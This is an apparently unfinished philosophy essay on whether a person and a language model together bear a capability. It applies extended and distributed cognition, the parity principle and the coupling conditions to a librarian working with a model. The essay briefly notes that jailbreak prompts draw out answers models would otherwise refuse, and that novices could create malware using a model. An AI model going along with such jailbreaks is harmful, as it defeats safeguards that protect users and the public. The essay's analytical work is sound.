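# Can a person and a language model together have a capability? Extended and distributed cognition as grounds for evaluating pairs

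## The question, and what it means to have a capability

Extended cognition and distributed cognition are two approaches in philosophy and cognitive science which hold that some thinking happens outside the individual head. Both are older than large language models, the text-generating programs behind chat assistants, but these models have given them a practical use. Developers and regulators want to know what a model can do, and the standard way to find out is to give the model test questions to answer alone. People, however, mostly use models by working with them. When a person and a model together do something that neither could do alone, it is unclear whether to credit the person, the model, or the pair as a whole.

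Suppose a librarian has to merge two catalogues. They list many of the same books under different spellings, and her library has unwritten rules about what counts as the same book, such as keeping a reprint separate if a donor gave it. She cannot program, so she describes the job to a language model, which writes a short program. She runs it and sees that it has merged a donated reprint with the ordinary edition. She explains the rule about donors, gets a second version, finds another mistake, and by the end of the afternoon has one clean catalogue. She could not have written the program, and the model could not have found out about the donors from the two files alone.

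There are three things one might say about this afternoon:

- The model can do it.
- The person can do it using the model.
- The pair can do it.

In conversation, people move between these claims without noticing, but the claims have different subjects and need not all be true. Three terms help keep them apart. A capability is what a thing would reliably succeed at if it tried, under suitable conditions. The bearer of a capability is the thing that actually has it. A pair is one person and one language model working on the same task.

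In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) study sentences of the form "M is able to φ", where M is a model and φ is a task. In a footnote they mention a second form, "U is able to φ using M", where U is a user. Neither form has the pair as its subject. They show that the second can be true when the first is false. Perhaps a certain model cannot create malware, for example, but inexperienced programmers can create malware using it. They say a complete account would explain how the two kinds of sentence relate, but leave that to another paper for reasons of space. That paper does not seem to have come out. It is missing from Harding's page on PhilPeople as of June 2026, from Sharadin's page on PhilArchive as of April 2025, and from the *Publications* page of Sharadin's research centre as of August 2026.

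"The librarian can do it using the model" and "the pair can do it" describe the same events, but they lead to different tests. If the capability belongs to the librarian, the natural experiment gives some people a model, gives others none, and measures the gain, which evaluators call uplift. If it belongs to the pair, the natural experiment is more like examining a single candidate, since it keeps the two together and tests what they can do across a range of tasks. But a carpenter can cut a plank using a saw, and few people would add that the carpenter and saw together are a further thing with its own ability to cut planks. Anyone who attributes the capability to the pair therefore needs to explain either how a language model differs from a saw or why the carpenter and saw should also count as having an ability of their own.

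The model's share of the work varies, and three versions of the librarian's job cover most of the range. In lookup, she merges the catalogues herself in a spreadsheet and asks the model for one fact, such as whether a ten-digit and a thirteen-digit ISBN can belong to the same edition. In dialogue, she and the model work the problem out over many turns, as in the afternoon described above. In delegation, she gives the model both files and a page of instructions, and it works alone until the job is done. Delegation requires code that calls the model repeatedly, runs its tools and keeps track of the work without a person directing each step. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call this code the harness. At first, the credit seems to belong to the librarian in lookup and to the model in delegation, with dialogue less clear, but these impressions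 may be wrong.

Three positions on where thinking happens bear on the choice.

Extended cognition is the view that a person's thinking can literally include things outside the body, such as a notebook the person reliably consults. On this view, the librarian's exchange with the model might be part of her thinking in the same sense as her silent reasoning is.

The rival view, embedded cognition, holds that thinking stays inside the person but depends heavily on outside aids. Mark Sprevak calls it the more conservative view in *Extended Cognition* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019). Its defenders can agree that the librarian depends heavily on the model and still count the model as an aid.

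Distributed cognition is an approach that studies people, tools and their exchanges as one information-processing system. A researcher using it would trace the donor rule from the librarian's memory into her message, then into the program, and finally into the catalogue, without having to ask whose thought it was at each step.

### When a model is able to do something

All three positions concern thinking, which is different from having a capability. Before asking whether a pair has a capability, it helps to know what it takes for anything to have one. Harding and Sharadin draw on a long philosophical literature on human abilities. Their running example is a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries.

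To find out whether Kevin can tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries, a tester has to decide what will count as telling them apart. The obvious plan is to show him genuine and forged vases one at a time and check his verdicts. Each vase is then a query, and each query has a success condition, which is that Kevin's verdict matches what the tester already knows. The tester could instead ask him to list the marks of a genuine Ming vase. Testing him on Yuan dynasty vases could be a bad plan, because success with them would be evidence about Ming vases only if the two are sufficiently alike. The tester also has to decide how good the light is, how long Kevin gets with each vase, and whether he may pick it up and feel the glaze. These are background conditions, which are whatever the tester varies or holds fixed around the thing under test without counting it as part of that thing. For a language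 model, they include the wording of the prompt that surrounds each question.

Harding and Sharadin set out three demands on any account of capabilities. The first is reliability. If Kevin sees one vase and judges it correctly, he may have been lucky. They illustrate this for models with an imaginary program, UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token (a word or piece of a word) at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM has a tiny chance of giving any answer that a real language model has given to the same question, but we shouldn't conclude that it is able to do nearly everything. How much reliability to require depends on the task. They note that a tester may worry if there is any situation at all in which a model produces hate speech.

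Harding and Sharadin's second demand is that the account separate competence from performance, a distinction they take from cognitive science. Kevin keeps his ability to spot forgeries even when distraction or poor light stops him from using it. Similarly, a language model's scores depend heavily on how testers prompt it. They rise when the prompt includes a few worked examples or tells the model to reason step by step. "Jailbreak" prompts draw out answers that the same model would otherwise refuse to give. Harding and Sharadin hold that such prompts change how the capability is drawn out without changing the capability itself. Van Duijn and colleagues make a parallel point about a child who fails a psychological test because she does not understand how the question is worded.

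These two demands suggest a simple definition: a model can do a task if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds. Harding and Sharadin think that most people in machine learning use something like this definition, but that it is wrong because it leaves out the third demand, non-coincidence.

Suppose Kevin gets every vase right. He might have seen all of them before, labels included, and memorised which was which. Or he might be sorting the vases by how worn they look, in a collection where the shabby ones happen to be the fakes. In both cases he succeeds reliably without showing that he can detect forgeries. They give a small example for models, in which a user instructs a model to output 57 whatever she asks, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct but is no evidence that it can add. In a variant, the user tells the model to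 output a random number between 50 and 60, and the number happens to be 57.

The problem in this toy example is common. Harding and Sharadin report that BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of logical inference largely by relying on shallow rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when researchers built examples where these rules gave the wrong answer. GPT-4 had memorised most of a well-known set of questions about cause and effect.

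Their remedy is to add a condition about trying. The full analysis runs as follows:

> A model M is able to φ if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which, across the queries for φ, M reliably succeeds at φ-ing whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at φ-ing.

"Trying" is their shorthand for the clause about explanation, and they don't insist on the word. The analysis requires a way to tell when an output is directed at the task, but it doesn't require the model to have intentions. In the behavioural test they propose, the output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. If the tester replaces 23 with 24, a model that is adding will change its answer, whereas a model that is repeating the number it was told to repeat will still output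 57. If the tester then restores the 23 and writes "plus" instead of the plus sign, a model that is adding will give its original answer, whereas a model that is producing random numbers will probably give a different one. An output can pass both parts of the test and still be wrong, which is appropriate because people also try and fail.

An evaluator can therefore put many queries to the model under several sets of background conditions, discard the outputs that are not attempts, and score the rest. Refusals are not attempts, so they do not count as failures. If, under at least one set of conditions, the model reliably succeeds when it tries, it has the capability. A model that hardly ever attempted a task could be wrongly credited with a capability because it would have hardly any failures, and Harding and Sharadin warn against claiming an ability where the model tries on only a very narrow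 range of queries. They also acknowledge that behaviour may not settle the matter. Two capabilities could produce exactly the same behaviour under all conditions, and a tester would then have to examine the model's internals to tell them apart.

This analysis still makes sense if M is a pair instead of a model. If the librarian and the model can merge catalogues together, the catalogue they produce should change when the donor rule changes, and stay the same when the two files are saved in a different format. So we can at least state what it would mean for a pair to have this capability. To test whether it does, we have to know what is part of the pair and what is only part of its surroundings.

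### Where the tested thing stops

It is easy to tell where Kevin ends and the lighting begins, but surprisingly hard to tell which parts of a system belong to the language model. The core of a language model is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and scores every token in the vocabulary on how well it would do as the next one. To chat with it, a user needs other software to split the text into tokens and to choose the next token using the scores. A commercial product usually adds a good deal more, such as instructions that the developer inserts before the user's first message, filters that screen inputs and outputs, and connections to outside tools.

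Harding and Sharadin treat the core function as the model and everything else as background conditions, because researchers vary everything else when they test models. They generalise this into what they call the fixed-point perspective, which says that it makes sense to treat a feature as part of a model to the extent that it stays the same across all evaluations of that model. If the surrounding machinery becomes elaborate enough, with chains of calls to a model feeding into one another, they think it is appropriate to speak of a new model. They regard the boundary as largely a matter of convention and think the best one is whichever is most useful for evaluation.

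Others attribute capabilities to systems that include more than the model. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that a capacity a bare model lacks may arise in the system once somebody adds a harness or places the model among other agents. Their example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game, in which explicit steps of reasoning and checking turned failed coordination into reasonable play. They compare the harness's stored logs to the notebook in the extended cognition literature. So in delegation, the capability may belong to a system larger than the model, even if that system doesn't include the librarian.

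It is harder to say where the librarian belongs. An ordinary benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, has no user, only a template that turns each query into a prompt. When Harding and Sharadin consider a model that the public reaches through a web page, they treat the user as the source of variation in the prompts, since the developer fixes everything else. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) turns the same distinction into a reporting scheme. It divides the "evaluated subject" into its identity conditions and its "operational context", and has evaluators record how many times the subject and the user interact, which places the user outside the subject. It treats studies that measure the effect of giving people help from an AI system as a different kind of evaluation. The scheme has no category for a user who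 is part of the subject, but it is meant to describe current practice, which could be incomplete.

Under the fixed-point rule, what belongs to the thing under test depends on what the test holds fixed. If we try a single model with many users, the model is fixed and the users are a background condition, though possibly an important one. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* reports experiments in which 3,750 participants submitted nearly 37,000 prompts. On a task with fixed criteria and an unambiguous goal, roughly half of the improvement from a model upgrade came from the way users adapted their prompts. On an open-ended creative task, the improvement came mainly from the model. If we instead try a single librarian with many models, she is the fixed point and the model is a background condition, like the lighting in Kevin's room. If we keep one librarian and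 one model together and vary only the catalogues, both stay fixed, so by the same reasoning both belong to the thing under test.

A defender of the rule might correctly reply that it covers *all* evaluations of a model, and that no user is present in all the evaluations of any public model. This shows that the user is not part of the model, but it leaves open whether she is part of whatever has the capability or only a background condition. To apply the rule to that question, we would first have to decide whether to survey evaluations of the model, the librarian or the pair, which is the choice we wanted the rule to help us make. The rule works well for tokenizers and filters, where everyone already agrees that a model is under test. But a boundary drawn by convention would in any case give nobody a reason to prefer one answer if evaluators found the other convenient.

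### The argument for the pair

Extended and distributed cognition seem to offer such a reason, because if the librarian and the model form one cognitive system, the boundary around them is more than a convention. The argument from that claim to a change in testing has five steps.

1. Whether something has cognitive status, that is, whether it counts as part of thinking, depends on the role it plays and not on where it is.
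2. Some people and models are coupled tightly enough for the model to play such a role.
3. So some pairs are one cognitive system.
4. That system, and not a part of it, has the capability.
5. Evaluation should test the bearer of a capability, and so it should test those pairs.

Step 1, that role matters and location does not, is a general thesis in the philosophy of mind. It goes against a persistent habit of treating location as important. When Harding and Sharadin explain why Kevin's competence survives bad lighting, they add in brackets that "it's in his head!" This is harmless for Kevin as described. But suppose he detects with the help of a reference book he has carried for thirty years. Someone who accepts step 1 will ask why the book's location should matter more than what Kevin does with it. According to Sprevak, one main line of argument for extended cognition is that an outside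 process counts as cognitive because it works in the same way as an inside one.

The claim that some pairs are coupled tightly enough is partly empirical, and the three running cases do not support it equally. A lookup takes seconds. A dialogue can last for hours, with each side's contribution depending on the other's last one. Delegation takes a long time but involves very little exchange. A standard conceptual objection, listed by Sprevak, is that tight coupling shows that two things influence each other but not that they make up one process. Philosophers call this further relation constitution, and without it a pair is not one cognitive system, however close the coupling.

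The conclusion is also ambiguous, because the two views identify different systems. On the extended view, the system is the librarian, whose mind temporarily includes the model. On the distributed view, the system consists of the librarian and the model together and belongs to neither. Only the distributed view supports saying "the pair can do it". The extended view might instead support "the person can do it", with a broader idea of what a person includes.

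Step 4 moves from cognition to capability. Harding and Sharadin describe a useful case, though for a different purpose, in which a model can produce some kind of harmful output but a perfect filter blocks every instance. The model has the ability but the system of model and filter does not, so a whole can lack an ability that its part has. The argument for the pair needs the reverse, a whole with an ability that its parts lack. One sign of this that researchers look for is measured synergy, in which a pair does better than the better of its two members working alone.

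The words "and not a part of it" still need a defence. Harding and Sharadin borrow a list of ordinary ability claims about things that are not agents, and one of them is that the human visual system can determine the colour of objects whatever the illumination. People can do that too, so whole and part share an ability, and it would be odd to insist that only one of them has it. The same list includes the claim that a warmer atmosphere can hold more moisture, and no one takes the atmosphere to be thinking. Having a capability therefore does not require being a cognitive system. This makes step 4 easier to reach, since the pair might have a capability even if extended cognition is false. But in that case the argument does not need steps 1 to 3.

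The last step concerns what evaluators ought to do, which depends on what they want to know. A developer deciding whether to release a model can withhold the model but not the librarian, so it might accept every claim about the pair and still prefer to test the model alone. Conversely, an evaluator might have a good reason to test people and models together without holding any view about cognition. Harding and Sharadin stress what psychologists call ecological validity, which is how closely a test resembles the conditions in which the ability will be used. If librarians are going to use the model in long conversations, a test without a librarian is to that extent a poor guide to what will happen in the library, regardless of who or what has the capability.

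## The parity principle

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) is the best-known defence of the idea that role matters rather than location. It begins with Tetris, a computer game in which shapes fall down the screen and the player turns them to fit the gaps below. Three people have to say whether a certain shape would fit. The first turns the shape in her head. The second can either do the same or press a button that turns the shape on the screen. The third lives in the future and can use either ordinary mental rotation or a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does.

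The first person is obviously thinking. Clark and Chalmers expect us to say the same of the third, because her implant does the same job inside her head. The second person's button does what the implant does, except that part of the work happens on a screen. If we are arguing about whether location matters, we can't use location as our reason for treating the second person differently.

Real players use the button this way. Clark and Chalmers cite David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who calculated that turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds with the button, including the time to select it, and about 1,000 milliseconds in the head. Players often turn a shape to find out whether it fits, before they have decided where to put it. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, an action that changes the world to help somebody think.

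Clark and Chalmers generalize from such cases to the parity principle. Suppose something outside the head does a job that we would not hesitate to call part of someone's thinking if it were done inside the head. According to the principle, it is part of that person's thinking.

Their other main example is about belief. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he reads in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address, and walks there too. We would ordinarily say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook. They also imagine a Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the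 skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. He walks to 51st Street, and they think he is best described as believing that the museum is there.

The philosopher Brie Gertler divides Clark and Chalmers's argument into a part about processing, which might cover a calculator that someone always carries, and a more contentious part about beliefs. The Tetris example belongs to the first part and the Otto example to the second. A language model could be relevant to both, since it can supply facts, as Otto's notebook does, and do some of the processing, as the button that rotates the Tetris shapes does.

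### The argument in premises

Clark and Chalmers do not number their premises, but the argument about Otto comes to this:

1. Whether something is a belief depends on the role it plays and not on where it is.
2. Inga's stored memory of the address is a belief, even while she is thinking about something else.
3. The entry in Otto's notebook plays the same role for Otto as that memory plays for Inga.
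4. So the entry is one of Otto's beliefs.

Premise 1 is close to functionalism, the view that what a mental state does, whatever it is made of, determines what kind of state it is. The premise rules out the objection that the notebook can't hold a belief simply because it is outside Otto. Clark and Chalmers challenge anyone who makes this objection to find a more basic difference underlying the one in location.

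That is a fair challenge, but premise 1 helps Clark and Chalmers less than it seems to. Someone might agree with them that location makes no difference, but start from a calculator on a desk, which she is sure does no thinking. She would reason that moving it into a skull would not change this, and so deny that the Tetris implant is part of anyone's thinking. Clark and Chalmers start from the implant, which they count as part of thinking, and infer that a process outside the head can be too. To decide between them, we would need to know what makes a process cognitive, and the parity principle assumes we can already recognise this.

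Hardly anyone rejects premise 2, although Clark and Chalmers suggest that doing so may be the most consistent way to resist their conclusion. If people's only real beliefs are the ones they are having right now, then Otto has no belief about the museum until he reads the page, and Inga has none until she remembers. Clark and Chalmers also mention that Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, suggested treating a person's own memory as an external resource that the real inner processes search. This treats memory and notebook alike by excluding both from the mind, which Clark and Chalmers suspect would make the mind smaller than most people would accept.

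Most of the debate has been about premise 3. Clark and Chalmers consider several differences between Otto's notebook and Inga's memory, and call them all shallow. Inga's connection to her memory is faster, but they imagine her friend Lucy, whose biological memory has an unusually slow link to the rest of her brain, and Lucy still has beliefs. Otto has to *see* his entry, but the Terminator, the film cyborg, sees his memories displayed across his field of vision, and they still seem to be memories.

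### How closely the notebook has to match

Robert Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, argues that the differences are much deeper, and supports this with results from the psychology of memory. In one type of experiment, people learn a list of pairs, such as the names of husbands and wives. The experimenter then says that all the couples have divorced and remarried, and asks them to learn the new pairs. People learn these more slowly than the first list because the old pairs interfere, an effect psychologists call negative transfer.

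If the subject can use a notebook, she writes down the first list, then the second, and reads the answers off the page. She has no trouble with the old pairs, and she has no learning curve because she gets everything right the first time.

Another result is the generation effect. Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower gave one group of people sentences that linked the words in each pair, such as "The cow chased the ball", and had another group make up their own. When given the first word of a pair, the second group was better at recalling the other. Rupert sees no reason why making up a sentence oneself should make it easier to find in a notebook. He didn't run these experiments with notebooks, but his predictions are hard to doubt. He grants that someone might be able to contrive a notebook that showed the same effects. But they would be optional in the notebook, whereas they are unavoidable in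 human memory.

If psychologists sort memories by how people learn, confuse and forget things, then Otto's entry isn't a memory, and premise 3 is false at the level of detail psychologists use. The usual reply is that parity concerns a coarser role, roughly that of holding information that guides what someone does. Clark illustrates this with a Martian whose biological memory stores exact images of pages of text. The Martian might never confuse an old list with a new one, but we would still say that it remembers, so human quirks of forgetting can't be a requirement for having a memory.

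The reply seems right on this point. If a language model confused new pairs with old ones, no one would take this as a sign that it had become part of the librarian's mind. But Rupert doubts that the coarser role explains much. He imagines a man who lives in a library and, in a very loose sense, "knows" everything in its books. The man can answer questions that other people can't, but most people can find the answer to a hard question if they have enough time and motivation. To explain how he differs from them, we have to say that he looks things up in the stacks, and the coarse description leaves that out. The philosopher Michael Wheeler calls this choice between finely and coarsely drawn kinds of mental state the "Rupert Dilemma".

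Mark Sprevak argues that a role coarse enough to admit Otto's notebook admits almost everything. Suppose a Martian is born with a library's worth of text stored in its head, and has not yet consulted most of it. If we are as liberal about what counts as part of a Martian's mind as Clark wants us to be, we should count this text. By parity, the mind of a person with a house full of unread books includes all of those books. We can exclude the books by requiring a closer match with human memory, but given Rupert's results, that requirement also excludes Otto's notebook. Sprevak thinks that functionalism leads to this absurd conclusion, and he counts this against functionalism as well as against extended cognition. His Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy article calls the general worry "cognitive bloat".

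Clark and Chalmers's coupling conditions, which concern how available and trusted a resource is, would exclude most unread books. But the text in the Martian's head might not meet all of those conditions either, so parity alone doesn't require us to impose them on books.

Other philosophers defend functionalism by denying that it leads to this result, but their replies don't support the claim that Otto's notebook holds his beliefs. *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* distinguishes what it takes to be a psychological state of any kind from what it takes to be a belief in particular. Human beliefs might need certain connections with consciousness or deliberate judgement, while Martians have a different set of states with their own connections. An unread book has neither set of connections, so its contents are not psychological states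 of either kind. The paper adds that the records in a human's notebook may lack the right connections too. Wadham, in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, criticises Sprevak's argument and also denies that the common-sense functionalism Clark relies on implies that minds extend.

### Complementing the brain

A second wave of writers stopped asking whether outside resources resemble the brain. Its best-known members are John Sutton and Richard Menary, who both have chapters in Menary's collection *The Extended Mind* (2010). According to Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the movement holds that whether an outside resource is part of thinking depends on how well it complements the brain and how closely the two work together. The resource doesn't have to mirror anything the brain does. Clark and Chalmers had already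 said something similar about language, which they call a complement to our inner states.

On this view, Rupert's results are no longer an objection. Otto's notebook is useful because, unlike human memory, it doesn't mix up old addresses with new ones. Similarly, the librarian would gain little from a model that could supply only what she already knows and made the same mistakes she does.

But the second wave also gives up parity's reason for counting the notebook as part of Otto's mind, which was that the notebook does what memory does. A saw complements a carpenter's arm without being part of the arm. So the second wave needs to explain how closely a person and a resource must work together to form one system, and why that closeness is enough. Premise 1 still holds, since location still doesn't matter, but the second wave can no longer combine it with premise 3.

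### The three running cases

Lookup, where the librarian asks the model a single question about ISBNs, looks most like Otto's case. But Otto wrote his entry himself, and Clark and Chalmers hold that he believed it before he looked, whereas the librarian may never have thought about ISBNs before she asked. Clark and Chalmers are much more reluctant to credit Otto with a standing belief if he has only looked something up once in a guidebook, and a single question to a model is more like that. The parallel is closer if the model keeps a record of her past conversations and she asks it what she decided in March about reprints, because that record does for her roughly what the notebook does for Otto.

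Dialogue is more like Tetris. Suppose the head of the library asks why donated reprints need their own entries. The librarian tells the model about the donations, and it drafts an argument that merging the entries would break promises to the donors. She reads the draft, decides that this is what she thinks, and sends it.

We can't apply the parity principle until we decide which inner process the draft matches. The draft might be like a thought that occurs to her, since sentences often come to mind before we have decided whether we agree with them. Or it might be like remembering an argument that a colleague once made, in which case the reasoning was the colleague's. In both cases some words come to her and she approves them. Choosing between the two comparisons would already settle most of what we wanted to learn from the principle.

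Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe something close to the first comparison. In their example, a speaker is looking for a word to describe a philosopher's prose, a colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker finishes the sentence with it. They call thinking "midtended", between intended and extended, when a generative system's contributions become a constitutive part of a person's intentional creation of something and the person keeps some sense of being its author.

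Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also sort cases by how finely the two contributions are interwoven. When a person and a system exchange complete pieces of work, they call it conversation, and they put ordinary exchanges with ChatGPT in this group. Midtended cognition needs something more like a model that completes the librarian's sentences as she types. By this classification, most of her afternoon was conversation, although her draft might seem to qualify as midtended cognition.

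They say a person might adopt generated text because it is what she was about to write, or what she would have written after some research. She might also adopt it out of trust, laziness, or fear that her own work would be worse. The text looks most like her own thinking when she was about to write it anyway, but then she could already do the task and the model only saved her time. She couldn't have written the program that merged the catalogues, so she can't have adopted it for that reason. Adoption is therefore weakest as evidence that the thinking was hers in the cases that make the pair interesting, where she couldn't have done the task alone.

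If the librarian delegates the job, she might leave it with the model in the evening and find a finished catalogue in the morning. The inner equivalent would be for her to read the files, go to bed, and wake up with the whole catalogue in her mind and no idea how it got there. Would that be her own thinking?

The process could still count as cognitive even though she isn't aware of it. Clark and Chalmers point out that much of what we do in retrieving memories and using language is cognitive but unconscious. But this process would also use a programming language she has never learned, and it would carry on unchanged if she remembered another donor's request at midnight. It has so few connections with the rest of her mind that she might reasonably describe it as separate from her. We would at least hesitate to call it hers, and the parity principle covers only what we would recognise without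 hesitation. Even if we were sure that the process was thinking, the thinking might be the model's alone, which would give us no reason to evaluate the pair.

### A notebook or a second person

Unlike Otto's notebook, which contains what he wrote in it, a language model generates replies. This suggests that the librarian is getting help from something like a colleague, and a colleague's thinking doesn't become hers just because it helps her. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo partly agree. They say theories of extended cognition have assumed that only the person generates anything, and they compare generative AI to clay that starts to shape itself by anticipating the potter's movements. They think working with such a system is closer to social cognition than to using a notebook, though it isn't quite either.

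Clark and Chalmers see no reason in principle why one person's mind should not extend into another's. They suggest that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs might do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. They mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered a name, and his wife Nell, who recognised people for him in crowded hotel lobbies. They also suggest that a waiter at someone's favourite restaurant might hold that person's beliefs about which meals they like best. So a language model's resemblance to a person doesn't by itself rule it out as part of a user's extended mind.

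But Nell Wooden and the waiter mainly store information. Clark and Chalmers also mention a collaborator, without discussing what happens when the collaborator disagrees. When the librarian objects to a proposed rule and the model revises the rule, the closest process within one mind is arguing with oneself, and that comparison works only if both sides of the argument are hers.

If the librarian had worked with a human colleague, the colleague's side of the exchange plainly wouldn't be part of the librarian's thinking, because the colleague has a mind of her own. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo deny that language models are autonomous agents. They think that a model's output has the structure of purposeful work because human purposes shaped its training, and that the model has no purposes itself. If they are right, the model's side of the exchange isn't the model's own thinking, but it doesn't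 follow that it is the librarian's. If they are wrong and the model is a thinker, then two thinkers worked on the catalogue, and showing that one mind can extend beyond the skull would not show that the two formed a single system.

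## The coupling conditions: availability, access and trust

Even if a model does no thinking of its own, using it once won't make it part of the librarian's thinking. To explain why Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind, Clark and Chalmers point to four features of the way he uses it:

1. It is constantly available. When something in the notebook would be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
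2. It is easily accessed. He gets the information directly and without difficulty.
3. He endorses it automatically. When he reads an entry, he accepts it.
4. He endorsed it in the past. He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers doubt that past endorsement is necessary for belief, since people may pick up beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering, without consciously accepting anything. They also treat the list as a matter of degree. As the features drop away, they say, it becomes less and less clear that the person has a belief, and in some cases there may be no definite answer.

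Clark later worked with three conditions, which philosophers call "trust and glue". The resource must be reliably available and typically used, the person must have easy access to it, and she must more or less automatically endorse what it provides, trusting it about as much as a clear memory (Oliveira 2025, *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*).

Clark and Chalmers proposed these conditions for stored beliefs, but the librarian mostly wants a problem solved. For processing, as in Tetris, they require less. The person and the outside resource must influence each other and jointly drive her behaviour, and she must do worse without the resource. They also require the coupling to be reliable, meaning that the resource is generally there when she needs it, but they don't mention endorsement.

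Past endorsement doesn't carry over to problem solving, because nobody endorses the product of 47 and 36 before working it out. But the Tetris player does trust her button, even though Clark and Chalmers don't list this as a condition. If the button sometimes swapped a shape for its mirror image, she would have to turn the shape in her head to check, and pressing the button would save her no work. Clark has also applied the idea of trust to reasoning. Oliveira reports that he, J. Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos say we must rely on a mind-extending technology as easily and unreflectively as we rely on our biological memory, reasoning and senses. So availability, access and automatic endorsement all seem to matter for problem solving.

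It is less clear whether these conditions are enough. *The extended hollowed mind* argues that comparing language models with calculators and search engines is reasonable when people hand over retrieval or a fixed procedure, but misleading when they hand over reasoning that brings many considerations together. Conditions that work for a notebook might therefore apply better to looking things up with a model than to reasoning in dialogue with it.

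### Availability

In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought that the Internet would probably fail their conditions, unless its user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. That description fits more people now. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 31 per cent of American adults reported interacting with AI several times a day. Otto opens his notebook much more often than that, but even he doesn't use it for everything, and Clark and Chalmers allow that one person may rely on another only in a specific domain, as a diner relies on a waiter. In the same way, the librarian might ask the model about every difficult catalogue entry and about nothing else.

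For her, availability also depends on what the model keeps. If it keeps nothing between conversations, she can still reach the model each morning but not what they worked out together, so she has to explain the donor rule again. An assistant with stored memory can carry the rule forward. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue in *AI as Part of Self* that this kind of personalisation turns a general-purpose aid into a partner whose behaviour depends on its history with one user. This matters for the idea of a pair because another copy of the same model, without the stored history, would be less useful to her.

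Otto also has more control over his notebook than she has over the model, which its provider can change, suspend or retire. New Scientist reports that Clark himself worries about how vulnerable people become if they extend their minds with online services that might become unavailable.

Something can be part of a person's mind even if the person could lose it. Clark and Chalmers argue this about Otto, whose notebook could be stolen, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain, and she temporarily loses access to her memories when she is asleep or drunk. By this standard, a short outage doesn't end the coupling. If the provider retires the model, the coupling ends, but the librarian may still have been coupled to it until then.

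A change that she doesn't notice is more of a problem. She opens the same window and gets the same kind of answer, but what she learned about the old model's strengths may no longer apply. The notebook she consults today is the same one she learned to trust, but she would need some way of knowing that this is still true of a model that somebody else maintains.

### Access and past endorsement

Clark and Chalmers's access condition is easy to meet. Lucy meets it even though her memory is slow. They would hesitate to ascribe beliefs to her only if she had to struggle to remember, with mixed results, or needed a psychotherapist's help.

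Asking a model a simple question is much easier than that. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues observe in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that chatbots usually seem to understand even badly worded requests. Harder jobs take more effort, and the librarian needed several attempts to get a working program.

Some of this effort went into the problem rather than into operating the model. She had probably never had to state the donor rule exactly, and finding out how to state it was part of working out what the catalogue should look like. The rest, such as uploading the files again or rewording a request the model had misread, resembles Lucy's trouble with her memory. Only that part counts against her, whereas all the effort would if she had been trying to retrieve a memory. By that measure, access to a model is fairly good, and better for people who have had practice.

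Generated text fails the condition of past endorsement almost by definition. The program that merged the catalogues didn't exist before the librarian asked for it, so she can't have already endorsed it. This doesn't matter if the question is about problem solving. If the question is about her beliefs, the condition gives the right result in the lookup case, because she had no beliefs about ISBNs before she asked.

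Requiring past endorsement limits which beliefs we attribute to a person, though Clark and Chalmers mention in a footnote that one could drop the historical conditions and consider only how the person is disposed to behave now. Suppose the librarian is disposed to ask the model about ISBNs and to accept whatever it replies. Without a historical condition, we might have to say that she already believes everything it would tell her about them. Sprevak's example of a house full of unread books is similar, except that the model has not yet written the answers she would be said to believe.

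A stored record of her own decision about reprints is a partial exception, since it is there because she endorsed the rule. Gutoreva and colleagues point out that personalised systems also build representations of a user's preferences and ways of reasoning. The user may never have seen these, let alone endorsed them. Clark and Chalmers ask, without answering, whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook.

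### The dilemma about automatic endorsement

Otto believes what he reads in his notebook without checking it. Margondai and colleagues think people should not treat a language model this way, because its answers express high confidence whether or not they are right. They conclude that someone who uses a model well does not meet the condition of automatic endorsement, so the model is "consulted, not extended".

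If the librarian checks every answer, she doesn't endorse the answers automatically, so the model doesn't become part of her thinking. If she checks nothing, she meets the condition, but she will repeat the model's mistakes. The second option is especially bad for the argument about pairs, because a capability requires reliable success. A pair might be as tightly coupled as the theory requires and, because of that, lack the capability that the coupling was supposed to explain.

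The dilemma is less serious when the model is nearly always right, because she can accept its answers without checking and still succeed. But if the model could have done the whole job without her, it is hard to see why the pair should get the credit. The interesting case is where she contributes something other than checking, such as the donor rule, and the model reliably handles the rest.

Checking can also be quicker than doing the work, though not in Tetris, where checking the button would mean doing the rotation again. The librarian can't read the program, but she can open the merged catalogue and look for a donated reprint, which takes a few minutes and uses knowledge the model lacks. So she can trust the code without trusting the result, and it is unclear whether she should count as automatically endorsing the model's work.

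### How often people accept wrong answers

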